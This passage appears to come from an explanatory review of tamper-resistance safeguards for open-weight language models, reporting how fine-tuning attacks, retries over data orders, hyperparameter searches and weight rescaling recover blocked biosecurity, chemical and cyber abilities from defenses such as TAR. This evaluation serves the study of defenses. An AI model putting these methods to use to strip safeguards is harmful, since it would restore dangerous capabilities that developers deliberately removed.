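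Besides the 26 attacks on the biosecurity version of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 24 on each of the other two versions, with three random seeds per attack. The table gives average accuracy on the blocked subject after the attacks, in percent. LLMU had the lowest accuracy after the attacks of the four methods in the main comparison that don't simulate fine-tuning. The last column shows TAR's accuracy above guessing as a share of the undefended model's.

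| Blocked subject | Attacks | No defense | LLMU | TAR | Share of the undefended margin, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 26 | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 22 |
| Chemical security | 24 | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 9 |
| Cybersecurity | 24 | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 17 |

This is good evidence that TAR blocks most of the attacks in the set. The average is weaker evidence of how hard the ability is to recover, because an attacker needs only one attack to work. In biosecurity, if 20 attacks had left accuracy at the level of guessing and six had fully restored it, the average would be 35.5 percent, almost exactly the reported figure. Tamirisa and colleagues report that nearly all attacks ended near the level of guessing. If so, a few must have recovered far more than the average.

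TAR had uneven results against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the range of its simulated attacks, all of which train the full set of weights. The uneven results against LoRA are a practical weakness because LoRA needs less memory than full fine-tuning and would be a natural choice for an attacker with modest hardware.

The test attacks also resemble the simulated ones in their data. In each subject, 20 attacks train only on harmful text from a collection that the simulated attackers also used. Two more train only on harmless text, and two combine harmless and harmful text. Biosecurity is the only subject with attacks that use harmful text from a collection not used in TAR's training, and it has two of them. Tamirisa and colleagues couldn't obtain an equally good unseen collection for chemical security or cybersecurity, so the low scores there show resistance mainly to familiar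 text.

### Errors in the first release

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested the defenses TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the original conclusions about both defenses did not hold when Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a different random seed, training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or fine-tuning dataset. Qi and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on such defenses in their current state.

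Tamirisa and colleagues then found two errors in their own work. One was the contaminated retain data, which made the first TAR models vulnerable to certain prompts. The other came from a software library, which ignored the random seeds they had set to determine the order of the training examples and used its default instead. As a result, the test attacks presented examples in orders that the defense had already trained against in simulated attacks.

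After correcting the error, they repeated the 1,000-step attack five times with different orders, and only then saw that the plateau became inconsistent after step 500. They also report that the plateau held for 500 steps across several orders in nearly all their other attacks. The averages in the table above are from after the correction.

The variation matters because an attacker can start again with a new order. Suppose one order in five breaks the defense within 1,000 steps. An attacker who tries ten orders then has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once, using at most 10,000 steps. An average over seeds describes the expected result of a single attempt.

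The corrected evidence on entropy plateaus supports resistance for about 500 steps against attacks similar to the simulated ones. The 1,000-step plateau above 7 nats did occur, but it depends on the order of the data as well as on the released weights.

### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues examined what happens when an attacker trains for longer. They applied six defenses to four chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B) and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Besides Booster and CTRAP, the defenses were:

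- Vaccine, which trains refusals to survive disturbances to the model's activations
- VAA, which concentrates on the refusals that harmful fine-tuning most easily erases
- a form of unlearning that trains for stability under small changes to the weights
- SDD, which teaches the model to answer harmful requests with unrelated, harmless text

Each attack fine-tuned the model with LoRA for three passes over 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, or 3,375 steps. Zloczower and colleagues tested the model at 21 points during the attack. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for the harmful request. They also measured general ability on 600 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests.

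All 72 models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release, with an average rise of 0.372 and a range of 0.022 to 0.520. The smallest rises are hardly failures, so the average and the comparison with undefended models are more informative than the count of 72. For Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so three passes of fine-tuning erased nearly all the benefit of every defense.

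Some defended models became harmful without losing ability. With Vaccine on Llama-2 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while average accuracy rose from 45.1 to 53.7 percent. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness reached 0.363 and fell back to 0.241, but accuracy dropped from 45.5 to 25.5 percent, leaving the attacker with a much less capable model. VAA on Zephyr resisted most clearly, with harmfulness never exceeding 0.069 at any learning rate, but the defended model's accuracy at release was only 42.5 percent, compared with 66.4 percent for the undefended one.

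Each run used a single seed and the same harmful data. Zloczower and colleagues used the 600 questions to choose the settings for four of the defenses, so the questions are not an independent test of ability.

The experiment did not include TAR or any other defense that raises entropy, so it is not direct evidence that entropy plateaus fail. Booster and CTRAP, the two tested methods that simulate an attack, simulate only one step, whereas TAR simulates 64. The attack by Zloczower and colleagues ran for 3,375 steps, almost seven times as many as TAR's standard 500-step attacks. But each step used only eight examples, so the attack used 27,000 examples, counting repeats, which is slightly fewer than the 32,000 in TAR's standard attacks.

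Their broader point, that a real attacker doesn't have to follow the defender's assumptions, does apply to TAR. They cite Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who advise people testing defenses against adversarial inputs to check that doubling the attack steps doesn't make the attack more successful. TAR's plateau doesn't clearly pass this check, because it was consistent at 500 steps but variable at 1,000.

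### What happens when the attacker searches for good settings

*TamperBench* varies the attacker's settings instead of the length of training. For each pair of model and attack, a search program tries 40 configurations. The benchmark reports the configuration with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that stay within its 10 percent limit on lost accuracy. This result is closer to the minimum over attacks than an average over fixed attacks is, although 40 trials can miss a stronger configuration.

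The table shows the results for TAR and its simplified version, TAR-V. Higher scores mean a more harmful model after the attack.

| Defense | Underlying model | Score reported | No defense | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, published weights | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst of all attacks | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| TAR, re-implemented | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average of malicious attacks | 0.85 | 0.79 |
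| TAR, re-implemented | Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B | Average of malicious attacks | not listed here | no effect |
| TAR-V, default or tuned | All three models | Full-strength LoRA attack | not listed here | 0.82 or higher |

The published weights lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, to 0.76, with the large loss of general ability already described. This is a partial success, but the attacker's model still gives useful answers to most harmful requests. The re-implemented version had only a small effect on one model out of three.

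*TamperBench* also tested TAR-V and Booster against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful data, and the defenses sometimes worked. With tuned settings, TAR-V lowered the score after the attack from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Booster lowered it from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Both still failed against the full-strength attack, so resistance to a short attack with little harmful data doesn't imply that the harmful ability is hard to recover.

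These tests measure refusals, for which TAR uses its preference loss instead of entropy, and *TamperBench* leaves the testing of defenses that block knowledge to later work. The scores therefore don't show whether an entropy plateau on biology text would survive a search over attack settings, but they do show that a defense can look much weaker under such a search than under fixed attacks. *TamperBench* cites a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues that found the same pattern across the field. Developers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas in independent tests the defenses resist several hundred at best.

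### Why removing information doesn't guarantee resistance

Testing more attacks cannot rule out a faster one, so a defender might look for a mathematical guarantee instead. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* proves that a released model is not guaranteed to resist harmful fine-tuning just because it contains no information about the harmful task.

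Information here means mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. The main counterexample is a model with a single weight a. Its input x is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is x.

```
output:                    a · x
loss:                      ½ · (a·x − x)² = ½ · (a − 1)²
released weight:           a = 0, so the output is always 0
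slope of the loss at a=0:  −1
after one step of size 1:  a = 1, so the loss is 0
```

The released model gives the same output for every input, so its output contains no information about the correct answer. Yet one step of fine-tuning recovers the task completely. Any guarantee based only on the information left at release must also hold for this model, so even when that information is zero, the guaranteed number of fine-tuning steps needed to recover the task cannot exceed one.

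A second example has two weights and comes closer to the question of plateaus:

```
output:        a · b · x
loss:          ½ · (a·b − 1)²
slope for a:   (a·b − 1) · b
slope for b:   (a·b − 1) · a
```

With a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0, and one step of size 1 again reaches a loss of zero. With a = 0 and b = 0, the output is also always 0, but both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never moves and the loss stays at 0.5. Changing b from 0 to 1 by hand leaves every output at 0, and fine-tuning then succeeds in one step. The loss can therefore be completely flat for an attack that uses only gradient descent, even when the ability is easy to recover another way.

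In a large language model, an attacker can also rescale some of the attention layers' weights without changing the model's outputs. Rescaling changes the gradients, so the model may learn faster or slower. The information content stays the same, so a guarantee based on information has to hold for the fastest-learning version of the weights.

The paper tests this on two published models with 6.9 billion weights each. The developers of one filtered text related to biological threats out of its pretraining data, and the other was pretrained on unfiltered data. The attack ran for 293 steps on biosecurity questions, with three seeds. The table gives percent accuracy on the attacker's training questions and on separate questions, and the median number of steps before training accuracy reached 60 percent.

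| Model | Training questions | Separate questions | Steps to 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

Rescaling the filtered model closed the whole gap on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model made it look more resistant than the filtered one, although rescaling removed none of its knowledge. The paper concludes that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once rescaling is taken into account. On separate questions, however, the rescaled filtered model was 6 points below the unfiltered one. With only three seeds and standard deviations of 2 to 5 points, the experiment can't show whether that gap is real.

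Unlearning was also vulnerable to rescaling. In a small BERT model that had unlearned a task, rescaling cut the number of steps needed to recover it from 280 to 25, with the same outputs at release and the same attack data. This comparison used only one seed.

### What the argument means for entropy

A perfectly uniform output is the same whatever the preceding text, so it contains no information about the next token. Max Entropy trains for uniform outputs only at release, so the counterexample applies to it, and fine-tuning did restore nearly all of the biosecurity knowledge it had blocked. TAR trains for uniform outputs at many points along simulated attacks, so it also constrains how the model changes during fine-tuning, which the paper identifies as what is missing for a guarantee. But TAR trains this constraint only against the attackers it simulates, with no proof that other attackers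 will behave similarly.

Nearly uniform outputs are also weaker evidence than perfectly uniform ones. Raising the correct token's logit by 5 at every position, as in the earlier example, hardly lowers the entropy but makes the correct token about 150 times as likely as any other. Picking the most likely token at each position would then recover the blocked text word for word, so high entropy alone can't show that the knowledge is gone. Post-attack accuracy near guessing is better evidence because such a model would score higher, though low accuracy can also mean that the attacked model has lost its general ability.

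None of TAR's simulated attacks or its 26 test attacks rescales the weights first. It is hard to predict how much rescaling would speed up an attack on TAR, because the paper's exact result holds for plain gradient descent, while most of TAR's test attackers use AdamW. Rescaling would still have an effect under AdamW. AdamW moves large and small weights by similar amounts, so rescaling a weight changes the size of each step relative to that weight.
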